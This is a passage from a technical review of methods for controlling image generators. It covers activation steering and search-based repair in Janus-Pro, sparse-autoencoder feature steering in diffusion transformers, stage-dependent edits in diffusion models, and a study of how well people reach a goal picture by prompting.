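All the attributes studied can be set by copying from a donor picture, but only colour can be set with a single direction along the whole sequence. Almost none reach the last level of control. A user who wants to set an attribute without a donor picture therefore has a direct method only for colour.

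One direction can't rearrange a scene because the same vector is added at every position, in the left half of the picture as in the right, so nothing in it specifies that a cup should move from one side to the other. On Lumina-mGPT 2.0, attempts to change the layout this way made the picture collapse. Huang gives the same explanation for size and material, but it seems weaker for material, since turning a wooden chair into a metal one requires no rearrangement. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests another reason, based on its finding that the values of many attributes in text-to-image models lie along curves rather than straight lines.

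Reading a property from a model's state is not always easier than steering it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested language models on 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, steering worked even though the readout did not find the answer in the state, while in only 3 the readout found the answer but steering failed. The study used the model's own output layer as the readout, so a trained probe might have found more.

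### Repairing a failed picture

For attributes that no single direction can set, Huang uses search instead. After Janus-Pro draws a picture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists which requested properties are wrong. The program looks up the window for each of them, picks 16 positions and adjusts the states there. If an object is in the wrong place, the program uses a contiguous block of early tokens. Otherwise it spreads the positions evenly across the windows. Janus-Pro then redraws the picture, and the cycle repeats until GPT-4.1 accepts the result or the attempts run out.

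The adjustment uses REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. In simplified form, each step changes the chosen states $z$ by

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_z \log p(\text{tokens} \mid z),$$

where $R$ is GPT-4.1's score for the redrawn picture, $b$ is a baseline score and $\eta$ is the step size. Tokens that led to a better picture than the baseline become more probable, and tokens that led to a worse one become less probable. The user never sets a colour or a count. The judge's score takes the place of a value, so the method provides a test of success but none of calibration.

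Huang tested it on GenEval++, a benchmark introduced by *Echo-4o* (2025). It has 280 prompts, 40 for each of seven types, and GPT-4.1 marks a picture as correct only if it meets every condition. An older benchmark, GenEval, uses simpler prompts and checks pictures with an object detector, which sometimes rejects correct pictures of unusual things such as a green hot dog. According to *FiRe* (2026), models are less likely to score near the maximum on GenEval++.

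The comparison changed only the positions of the edited tokens and kept their number, the optimiser and the reward fixed. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the results for Huang's method.

| Prompts | No repair | Early | Middle | Late | Random | Matched to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 45.0 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Count | 30.0 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
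| Colour and count | 12.5 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Colour and position | 30.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| Position and count | 7.5 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Position and size | 35.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Several counts | 12.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| All, judged by GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 43.6 | 29.3 | 23.2 | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| All, judged by Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 54.1 | 37.3 | 33.8 | 50.9 | 58.2 |

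Matched windows raised accuracy from the unrepaired model's 24.6% to 46.8%. Since GPT-4.1 supplied the reward, the diagnosis and the final score, some of this gain could have come from fitting the model to GPT-4.1's judgments. But accuracy also rose, by 27.7 points, when scored by Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model that took no part in the repair. The advantage over late windows is equally secure, with 69 prompts that only the matched windows got right and 3 that only the late windows did.

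The margin over early tokens is much smaller, at 9 prompts out of 280. The matched windows alone were right on 55 prompts, and the early windows alone were right on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. Under Qwen3.5-9B, the lead is 4.1 points and statistically significant ($p = 0.033$), so the advantage may be real but small.

The two simplest prompt types account for 8 of the 9 prompts by which matched windows lead overall. This is unexpected given Huang's argument that matching matters most when a prompt combines several attributes, because no fixed window can reach them all. Over the five types with several conditions, matched windows got 81 of 200 prompts right and the early tokens got 80. Matched windows had a clearer lead, 45.0% to 38.3%, on the three of those types that pair count or position with colour or size.

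The colour results don't fit the profiles well either. If the middle of the picture is the best place to change colour, the middle window should beat the early one on colour prompts, but each got 19 of 40 right. The unrepaired model got 18, and random windows got 25. The matched method also spreads its positions out, so part of its advantage may come from the spacing.

Huang also tested edits placed without using the profiles, trying eight fixed windows in the sequence for 183 failed prompts. The share of repaired pictures fell from 33% for the earliest window to 2% for the latest. Repairs were more common where the window overlapped the profile of the failed attribute (rank correlation 0.26).

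The order in which tokens are generated could explain much of this pattern more simply. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so an edit near the top lets the model redraw almost the whole picture, while an edit near the bottom leaves most of it unchanged. Early windows would then repair more failures even if no attribute had its own window. Comparing attributes at the same window position would distinguish the two explanations.

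Matching seems most useful when attempts are limited. On the older GenEval, it repaired 48.1% of failed pictures in one attempt, compared with 37.4% for early tokens. After six attempts, the figures were 77.1% and 74.8%.

### Searching in words as well as in image tokens

The early-token method in these comparisons comes from *MILR* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In the full system, Janus-Pro writes a short plan of the picture before drawing it. The system then uses REINFORCE to adjust the states behind the first 20% of the plan's tokens and the first 2% of the image tokens (about 11 tokens, or half of the top row). Huang's version adjusts only image tokens, so beating it does not show that a method would beat the full system.

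MILR raised Janus-Pro's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.95, but it used the benchmark's own scorer as the reward, which nobody has in ordinary use. With other scorers, the result was between 0.79 and 0.87. The lowest result came from using Janus-Pro to score its own pictures. It can do this because a separate encoder feeds existing pictures into the same transformer, as *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes. Generating 20 pictures and keeping the one the benchmark's scorer rated highest reached 0.91, so selection alone could account for most of the gain.

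Some images scored high without matching the prompt. For "a bench above a spoon", the search ended with an image of the bench below the spoon, which still received a high score. A penalty for moving far from the original states reduced such errors.

Mi and colleagues also compared where to make the adjustment. Adjusting the first 2% of image tokens scored 0.93 and adjusting a random selection scored 0.90, while adjusting a larger share of the early tokens tended to lower the score. They chose the early tokens based on *Anchor Token Matching* (2025), a study of picture editing, which they cite as finding that early tokens govern a picture's overall structure. This agrees with Huang's results for count and position. But adjusting only the written plan scored 0.94, so searching over the text repaired these pictures as well as searching over the image tokens.

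Search is slow because every step requires generating and evaluating a new image. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) instead trains small networks to adjust Janus-Pro's predictions during generation, including one that learns when to intervene. This improved the GenEval score by 16%. The added networks use a summary of the image generated so far, and a user cannot give them a value for a single attribute.

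### Hidden vectors that a generator learns to use

Another way to close the gap is to train the generator to use a signal. *Latent Action Control for Reasoning-Guided Unified Image Generation* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with BAGEL, which produces images by a gradual process related to diffusion, not token by token. The modified model first computes a series of hidden vectors, called latent actions, in four groups: a plan, a rough draft, a diagnosis of likely errors and a refinement. It then generates the image conditioned on these vectors.

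During training, a teacher model wrote the plan, the diagnosis and the refinement, and the program turned these texts into target vectors. The target for the draft came from the visual features of a flawed picture that BAGEL had drawn for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusted both the vectors and the drawing process based on a score for the finished picture. The GenEval score rose from 0.77 to 0.82, with the largest gains in colour and position, though counting got slightly worse. Training on the same pictures without the hidden vectors brought almost no improvement.

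A generator can ignore a signal it receives, as decoders do after posterior collapse, so Zhai and colleagues tested whether the trained model uses the vectors by altering them. Setting them to zero lowered the GenEval score by 7.9 points, replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 5.4, and shuffling the groups lowered it by 2.5, so the generator clearly uses them. But the drop from zeroing is larger than the original gain, which suggests that the trained model has come to depend on the vectors even for things that BAGEL could do without them.

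These tests show that the vectors matter as a whole. Zhai and colleagues never tried to set a single attribute, so the tests don't show that someone could pick out the part that represents "blue" and change it to "red".

### Models that draw from coarse to fine

In Janus-Pro, the early tokens are also the top of the picture, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and place. Some newer token-based models avoid this by drawing the whole picture at low resolution first and then adding detail at larger and larger scales. With $r_k$ for all the tokens at scale $k$ and $c$ for the prompt, they follow the rule

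$$p(r_1, \dots, r_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_{<k}, c).$$

Here an early edit affects the entire scene. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SACE* that the first scale, which has only one position, permanently fixes every concept in the prompt. They remove unwanted concepts from the model Infinity by retraining it at that scale alone, and in their examples this damages the pictures less than retraining at all scales.

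"Irrevocably" is probably too strong. Infinity's developers trained it with random errors in the earlier scales so that it would learn to correct them at later scales. Other methods also intervene more widely. *ScaleErasure* (2026), for example, shifts the model's predictions from an unsafe concept to a safe one at selected scales, tokens and individual bits.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, searched across layers, scales and positions together. Their score for a position $p$ measures how much information attention brings there from the words that name the concept. For a single attention head it is

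$$\Big\| \sum_{j \in \text{concept}} A_{p,j}\, v_j \Big\|,$$

where $A_{p,j}$ is the attention from position $p$ to word $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that the word contributes. A high score is only a correlation, like a probe's accuracy, so Jiang and colleagues followed it with an intervention. At the 5% of places with the highest scores, they replaced the prompt's text with a neutral version, such as "a person" for "the Batman".

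On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, this reduced detections of nudity in Infinity's output from 211 to 55, and detections of violence from 1,282 to 251. The nudity edit was not very selective, since it also worsened the FID on ordinary captions from 29.3 to 52.4 and made the pictures match those captions less well. Retraining the model only at the chosen places kept the FID at 29.9 but left 75 detections of nudity. Removing a concept is also easier than setting a value, since any picture without the concept counts as a success.

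The effect of editing one token also depends on the tokenizer. A Janus-Pro token describes one small patch, so no single token encodes the lighting of a scene. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) examines a tokenizer that compresses the whole picture into a short list of tokens not arranged in a grid. Certain positions in this list correspond to background blur, lighting or image quality, and copying the token at one of these positions from a reference picture to another picture transfers that property.

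## Steering diffusion transformers with single sparse features

A sparse autoencoder trained on a diffusion transformer learns thousands of features, each with a direction that can be added to the model's internal state, but the user still has to find the right one. Xu and colleagues developed D-Scope, which uses a text query such as "red dress" to pick a single feature and adds its direction only where the dress is. The best of these features raised the picture's match with the query by about four fifths as much as a direction computed from a picture that already showed the desired property.

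### Finding a feature from a text query

Earlier ways of choosing a feature needed more preparation. In one, a person or a vision-language model describes every feature, and the user searches the descriptions. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) instead ran the generator on two similar prompts, such as one for a bunny and one for a pig, and picked the features whose activity differed most. Like activation patching, this requires a run that already produces the desired picture.

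D-Scope searches the image patches that activate each feature. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and located the position in each picture where a given feature was most active. For each feature they kept the 64 pictures with the strongest activity and cut out a small patch around that position. They then used SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space, to compute a visual centroid for the feature:

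$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\Big).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is patch $j$ of feature $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation on that patch, $E_V$ is SigLIP 2's image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length 1. Patches that activate the feature more strongly get more weight. D-Scope leaves out any feature that was active in fewer than 64 pictures.

SigLIP 2's text encoder turns the query $q$ into a vector $t(q)$ of length 1. In direct retrieval, D-Scope picks the feature whose centroid is most similar to this vector. But "red dress" names an object as well as a colour, and the best match may be a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval therefore subtracts the vector for "dress":

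$$r = \nu\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\; r \cdot v_i.$$

Suppose "dress" and "red" are perpendicular directions, and the vector for "red dress" is 0.8 along the first and 0.6 along the second. Direct retrieval scores a general dress feature at 0.8 and a red feature at 0.6, so it selects the dress feature, which is of little use if the picture already contains a dress. Subtracting "dress" leaves −0.2 and 0.6, or −0.32 and 0.95 after scaling, so the red feature now scores higher. Real embeddings don't separate objects from colours this neatly. If the prompt already specifies a green dress, D-Scope subtracts "green dress" instead, so the difference points from green to red.

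### Adding the feature within a mask

D-Scope first generates the picture without steering, and a segmentation model called SAM 3 marks the object. It then generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise. At every denoising step it replaces the state at each position by

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u_{i^*}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $h_{t,p}$ is the residual-stream state at step $t$ and position $p$, after the block on which the SAE was trained.
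- $M_p$ is the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
- $\rho$ is the steering strength.
- $R(t)$ is the typical length of a state at that block and step, measured on 200 unsteered pictures.
- $\hat u_{i^*}$ is the retrieved feature's direction, scaled to length 1.

The edit directly changes only the positions inside the mask, but attention in later blocks can spread the change to other positions. The mask also lets the edit target a chosen region, which adding a vector at every position can't do.

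### Reconstruction and usable features

A search can find only features that the SAE has learned to use. To see how training affects the number of these features, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, both of which can generate an image in one step. The SAEs covered five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the input. Each had 18,432 features for representing states of 1,152 numbers.

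They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - \hat h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the state $h$. One SAE, trained on layer 2 of Nitro, reached 0.9997. Yet only 1.5% of its features, fewer than 300, had been active during the last 256,000 positions processed in training. In a sample of 184 features, just one was active in enough pictures to provide evidence of what it represented. Someone searching this dictionary for a red feature would have almost nothing to choose from, despite the nearly perfect reconstruction.

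The measure may explain part of the contrast. Xu and colleagues pool all the numbers in all the states before computing the variance, so constant differences between coordinates count as variance too. Suppose the states have two coordinates, one near 100 and the other near 0, each varying with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is about 2,501, and an SAE that always outputs (100, 0) leaves a variance of only 1 unexplained. This SAE scores 0.9996 without using any features, because its bias term can supply the constant output.

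In all 30 pairs of SAEs that differed only in layer, the SAE at layer 26 explained less variance than the one at layer 2 but used more of its features.

The steering experiments used only layer 14, so they did not include the SAE with the 0.9997 score. At layer 14, more accurate reconstruction did not mean better steering. On SANA-Sprint, the SAE with the best contrastive steering score explained 0.946 of the variance, while the one with the worst score explained 0.967.

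The SAEs at this layer had between 373 and 18,298 searchable features. The three with the fewest were the three worst at steering on each generator, which suggests that having very few searchable features hurts steering. Among the other SAEs, having more features did not reliably improve steering. On Nitro, an SAE with 1,583 searchable features steered better than one with 18,189, although it explained less of the variance (0.935 against 0.973).

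Starting the SAE's bias term at the average state instead of at zero during training made the SAE use more of its features in every comparison. For the two sparsity rules that had left most features unused, this change gave 1.8 to 4.4 times as many searchable features and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, describe a similar gap in image classification with CLIP. Amplifying all the SAE features active in a picture raised accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points. Amplifying features chosen using the true labels of similar pictures raised it by up to 21.44 points. They conclude that the features most important for reconstruction need not be the most useful. But steering directly with CLIP's vectors and the same labels gained 20.16 points on the same test, so most of the improvement probably came from the labels.

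### A benchmark of 1,000 edits

To test control, Xu and colleagues chose 100 target properties, 20 from each of five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). Each property had ten prompts, five that left it unspecified and five that specified a competing value, such as a closed rose bud when the target was a rose in full bloom. The competing prompts test whether the feature can override the original prompt, which stays in place during steering.

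The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2's similarity score between the query and the part of the picture around the object,

$$\Delta = S\big(C_M(I), q\big) - S\big(C_M(I^{(0)}), q\big),$$

where $I$ is the steered picture, $I^{(0)}$ is the unsteered one, and $C_M$ crops both to the same box. Change outside the object is measured with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. Lower values mean that the surroundings stayed more alike.

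The researchers compared the features with two references. For the first, they rewrote the prompt to include the target property and kept the same noise. For the second, they added a dense direction, which is not limited to a single SAE feature, within the same mask. They computed this direction by subtracting the average state over the object in the original picture from the average in the picture with the rewritten prompt.

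The table multiplies all scores by 1,000. SANA is the slower, multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint was derived, and it reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro: gain | Nitro: outside change | SANA: gain | SANA: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Dense direction from the target picture | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
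| Single features from the best SAE | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

Single features from the best SAE reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain on the three generators. The averages over all 15 SAEs tested on each generator were 79%, 69% and 82%. These percentages are ratios of average similarity scores, not success rates. They also depend on which method is used as the reference. On Nitro, the dense direction gained less than rewriting the prompt did, and the best SAE's features reached only 62% of the gain from rewriting.

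Steering with single features changed the surroundings 42% as much as rewriting the prompt did on SANA-Sprint, 19% as much on Nitro and 57% as much on SANA. This helps someone who wants to keep the rest of the picture, but the mask probably accounts for most of the difference. The dense direction used the same mask and changed the surroundings less than the single features did on two of the three generators. The comparison doesn't show that sparse features are inherently more selective than prompts, because the rewritten prompt had no mask and could affect every position.

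The dense direction works better when a picture with the wanted property is available, since it had the larger gain on all three generators. The single feature has the advantage of not requiring such a picture.

Direct retrieval gave average gains of 21.8 on SANA-Sprint, 17.9 on Nitro and 19.8 on SANA. Contrastive retrieval raised these to 30.6, 19.9 and 28.4, and did better with all 15 SAEs on every generator. The surroundings changed less than with direct retrieval for 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro and 8 on SANA-Sprint, but more for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect on the surroundings is inconsistent because D-Scope chooses a feature by what activates it, whereas spillover depends on what the feature's direction does once added to the state.

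Colour and texture or pattern were easier to steer than local state or geometry. This fits Huang's results on Janus-Pro, where colour was the only attribute that a single direction could set. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, contrastive retrieval helped especially when the prompt specified a competing value, probably because the subtraction then removes that value from the query. Xu and colleagues chart these breakdowns without giving exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much weaker the features are when used to override a prompt.

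### Choosing the strength and judging the result

Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths between 0.05 and 1.5 for every picture and reported the one with the highest target gain. This favours steering, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be positive even if the direction is unrelated to the query. If the ten scores were independent random values with mean zero, the highest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Scores at neighbouring strengths are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but zero is still too low a baseline. The prompt-rewriting reference had only one attempt per picture and noise sample.

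The benchmark doesn't include a random direction tested at the same ten strengths, which would have been a better baseline. This matters because on Janus-Pro, when Huang added directions only to the earliest tokens, a random direction changed colours about as often as the colour direction did. The comparison between direct and contrastive retrieval partly makes up for the missing baseline. Both had the same choice of strengths, so contrastive retrieval's consistent lead shows that the choice of feature affects the score.

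The experiment also uses SigLIP 2 to retrieve the feature, select its strength and score the picture. If SigLIP 2 associates red dresses with evening lighting, D-Scope may retrieve a feature for evening lighting, and the resulting picture may score well without a redder dress. This kind of error would favour the retrieved features, because SigLIP 2 doesn't determine the dense direction or the wording of the rewritten prompt. Human raters or an unrelated classifier could check for it.

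Choosing the strength by target gain alone can also damage the rest of the picture for a tiny improvement. In one of the researchers' examples, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The researchers report only the best strength for each picture, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration, which is how the amount of the property changes with strength. A user could run the same search with SigLIP 2, but would have to generate ten pictures for each edit.

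### Removing a style

A separate experiment on removing artistic styles does include a control. For each of ten styles, Xu and colleagues selected the feature whose share of the total activity was most specific to that style. Wherever the feature's activation $z$ exceeded a threshold $\kappa$, they replaced it by

$$z' = \beta z, \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which reverses the feature's contribution to the state. In the control, they applied the rule for a different style.

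With the SAE chosen for SANA-Sprint, a trained classifier no longer detected the targeted style in 53.8% of pictures, compared with 3.5% in the control. On Nitro the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. The classifier still recognised the other styles about 95% of the time on average. The researchers chose each SAE using the same pictures they used to report its results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

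The control is also weaker than it looks. The rule changes a feature only where it is strongly active, and a feature for mosaics is unlikely to be active in a watercolour, so the control may have left most pictures almost unchanged. The classifier missed the intended style in 3.5% of SANA-Sprint pictures in the control, the same rate as in unedited pictures. A random change of the same size would have been a harder test.

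Some SAEs removed styles more often but also did more damage. One SAE for SANA-Sprint removed the intended style in 89.0% of pictures, but applying the rule for the wrong style also removed it in 49.5%. Without this control, that SAE would have looked like one of the two best for that generator. Results also varied by style and generator. Editing the mosaic feature removed the style from every picture on SANA-Sprint but from only 32.5% on Nitro, while for neon lines the rates were 2.5% and 90.0%.

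### Combining features and steering through the prompt

Surkov and colleagues had already used SAE features to edit pictures in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture's internal representation and then enlarges it, with shortcuts between the two halves. The researchers trained SAEs on the changes that four groups of transformer layers make to the residual stream. They ran each pair of prompts with the same noise, then added features from one run to the other and usually subtracted some of the features already there.

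They tested nine kinds of edit on 296 pairs of prompts. For the same amount of change to the picture, SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt than individual neurons or plain activation steering did in every category except deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Plain activation steering, which copies the whole difference between the runs, was highly effective. The SAE edits came close to it as the number of transferred features grew, but some used as many as 160, so these results don't show what a single feature can do. They kept only pairs for which SDXL Turbo had drawn everything relevant in both prompts, which excludes requests that the generator can't fulfil.

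Their work also shows how steering interacts with classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. With the guidance formula $\ell_u + s(\ell_c - \ell_u)$, suppose that adding a feature shifts either prediction by $\delta$. The final shift is then

- $\delta$ if the feature is added to both predictions,
- $s\delta$ if it is added only to the one with the prompt,
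- $(2s-1)\delta$ if it is added to the one with the prompt and subtracted from the other.

Suppose adding a feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$ and subtracting it shifts the prediction by $-\delta$. At a guidance scale of 5, adding the feature to the predictions with and without the prompt shifts the guided result by $\delta$. Adding it only to the prediction with the prompt shifts the result by $5\delta$, and also subtracting it from the prediction without the prompt shifts the result by $9\delta$. In SDXL, Surkov and colleagues found that adding a tiger-texture feature to both predictions had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it only to the one with the prompt. Adding it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

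SAE features can also steer an image generator through its text encoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, and Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers takes the same approach. This is more like rewriting the prompt than editing part of the image, because the text encoder runs before there are any image positions to mask.

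### Layout in early steps, style in the middle

When a model generates an image in many steps, a user can also choose which steps to apply a feature in. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which also has a U-Net.

The features active during the first step were enough to predict roughly where objects would appear in the finished picture, even though the model's estimate of that picture still showed no recognisable objects. The predicted and actual object regions had an average overlap score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. If two regions of equal size have that score, about 41% of each overlaps the other.

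To test control over layout, they then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. They did this for ten kinds of object. To change the style, they added one of three features, for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes, across the whole picture. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to words associated with the style.

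| Stage of the edit | Object in the requested quarter | Style similarity increased | Average increase | Overall change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The layout edits clearly worked only in the early stage, since an object would land in the requested quarter 25% of the time by chance. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and edits in the final stage changed only fine texture. The 69% and 78% figures are less impressive than they look, because a change unrelated to the style would raise the similarity about half the time.

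Tinaz and colleagues used a different strength for the layout edits at each stage, with settings of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, each scaled by the size of the SAE's activations. Stronger edits in the middle stage might have moved more objects, but the ones they tried already distorted the pictures. The early edits needed high strength, probably because the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the edited block. The researchers expect diffusion transformers to avoid this problem, but did not test one.

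These SAEs explained only about 50% to 63% of the variance in the steered block, but their features could still control layout. Adding a feature's direction directly to the state preserves the part that the SAE doesn't explain, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't affect the image.

Some SAEs take the sequence of denoising steps into account during training. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on diffusion transformers across denoising steps and finds features ranging from 3D structure to fine detail. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains SAEs on the sequence of states a U-Net passes through instead of treating each step separately.

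In a one-step generator, different layers may affect different properties, much as early and late steps do in a multi-step generator. Surkov and colleagues found that, of four groups of layers in SDXL Turbo, one mainly affected composition, a later one local details, and the last colour, texture and style. D-Scope steered at only one layer, which might partly explain its difficulty with geometry.

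In models with many denoising steps, starting an edit later may help preserve the rest of the picture, as it did when Surkov and colleagues delayed an edit in SDXL. D-Scope applied its features at every step of SANA, where they changed the surroundings more than they did on SANA-Sprint. Starting a colour edit only after the layout has settled might reduce those changes.

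## What people can obtain from image models through prompts

Anyone who steers an image generator through its internal features could also rewrite the prompt. On all three generators in the D-Scope benchmark, rewriting the prompt added more of the requested property than the best single features did. A latent control is therefore most useful where prompts fail, either because the model can't draw the picture or because the user doesn't think of a prompt that produces it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, isolated the second kind of failure by asking people to reproduce pictures that the model itself had drawn. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory.

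### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Let $S_m$ be the producible set of a model $m$, meaning all the pictures it can generate. A reward function $r(x)$ gives the value of a picture $x$ to a particular user, and $h(m,r)$ is the picture that this user ends up with. If $r^*_A$ is the highest reward within a set of pictures $A$, and $X$ is the set of all possible pictures, the user's shortfall splits into two parts:

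$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

Suppose a user rates pictures out of ten. The ideal picture scores 10, the best one the model can draw scores 9, and the one the user gets scores 5. The producibility gap is 1 (10 − 9) and the steerability gap is 4 (9 − 5), so this user would gain more from better control than from a model that can draw a wider range of pictures.

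Measuring the steerability gap normally requires knowing what the user wants and searching the whole producible set for the best match. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing a goal picture $x_g$ from the model and asking a person to get as close to it as possible. The reward is then $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$, where $d$ is the difference between two pictures as judged by other people. The highest possible reward is zero, and the model can reach it because it has already produced $x_g$. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and the steerability gap is $d(x_g, h(m,r))$.

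The goal picture depends on random noise as well as on a prompt, and the user doesn't know which noise produced it. In a follow-up, the researchers let users choose the random seed, the number that determines the noise, but average similarity to the goal barely changed (0.674 with a choice and 0.672 without). These users still didn't know which seed had produced the goal picture. When the researchers restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to a single seed, so that every attempt shared the goal picture's noise, people came closer to the goal. Part of the steerability gap therefore comes from details set by the noise rather than the prompt. The restricted model was also worse at matching pictures from other generators, so the restriction improved steerability but reduced the range of pictures the model could produce.

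### Five attempts at the same picture

The main study covered ten generators: four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 2 and 3, two Flux models, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. Each of the 277 participants worked on two goal pictures, 554 in all, and had five attempts at each. They saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. Other people then judged the 2,770 generated pictures.

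The raters would have been very satisfied with only 10% of the pictures and very unsatisfied with 27%. Practice helped little, since the fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. That share ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

To test whether poor descriptions were the cause, the researchers asked raters whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture it had produced. Raters chose the goal for 54% of first attempts and 62% of fifth attempts. Evidently, many users described the goal better than the model followed their description. This part of the gap should shrink as models follow prompts more closely.

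The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from trying several prompts. They gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from 100 of the sessions, without the goal or any picture, and had it write more detailed variations. They scored the picture closest to the goal with DreamSim, a model that approximates human judgments of similarity. People's best attempts scored 23% higher than their first. GPT-4o's variations achieved 52% of that improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 variations.

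Half of the participants' progress was not necessarily guesswork, because adding detail to a prompt may help even when the writer can't see the goal. Each attempt also used new noise, so someone who submitted the same prompt five times and kept the best picture would probably improve too. Testing repeated, unchanged prompts would have separated these effects.

The task is also stricter than most everyday use, because participants had to match one particular picture, while someone who wants a cosy kitchen will accept many different ones. The 60% figure is therefore higher than the failure rate in ordinary use, but it is relevant to anyone with an exact picture in mind.

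### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues then tried a control that needs words only at the start. The user writes one prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the program shows two variations of the resulting picture. The user picks one or keeps the current picture, and repeats this for four rounds. To make a variation, the program mixes the picture's starting noise $z$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$:

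$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}.$$

A small $s$ gives a slight variation, and $s = 1$ replaces the noise entirely. At $s = 0.5$, the resulting noise has a correlation of 0.71 with the original. The denominator keeps the variance at 1, so the result has the same distribution as the noise the model normally starts from. This avoids the untrained regions that can spoil edits to a code.

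In one version, reinforcement learning set the size of the change for each round, using 60,000 simulated sessions in which an artificial user always picked the picture closest to the goal. The researchers compared the methods in a study with 500 people, using general pictures and abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows the change in DreamSim similarity from the first picture to the last.

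| Method | Average gain, general pictures | Sessions improved | Average gain, tile patterns | Sessions improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The trained version produced more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts, and random variations produced 1.6 to 1.8 times that gain. The exact ratios are uncertain because the gain from rewriting has a standard error of 0.010 on general pictures and 0.015 on tiles.

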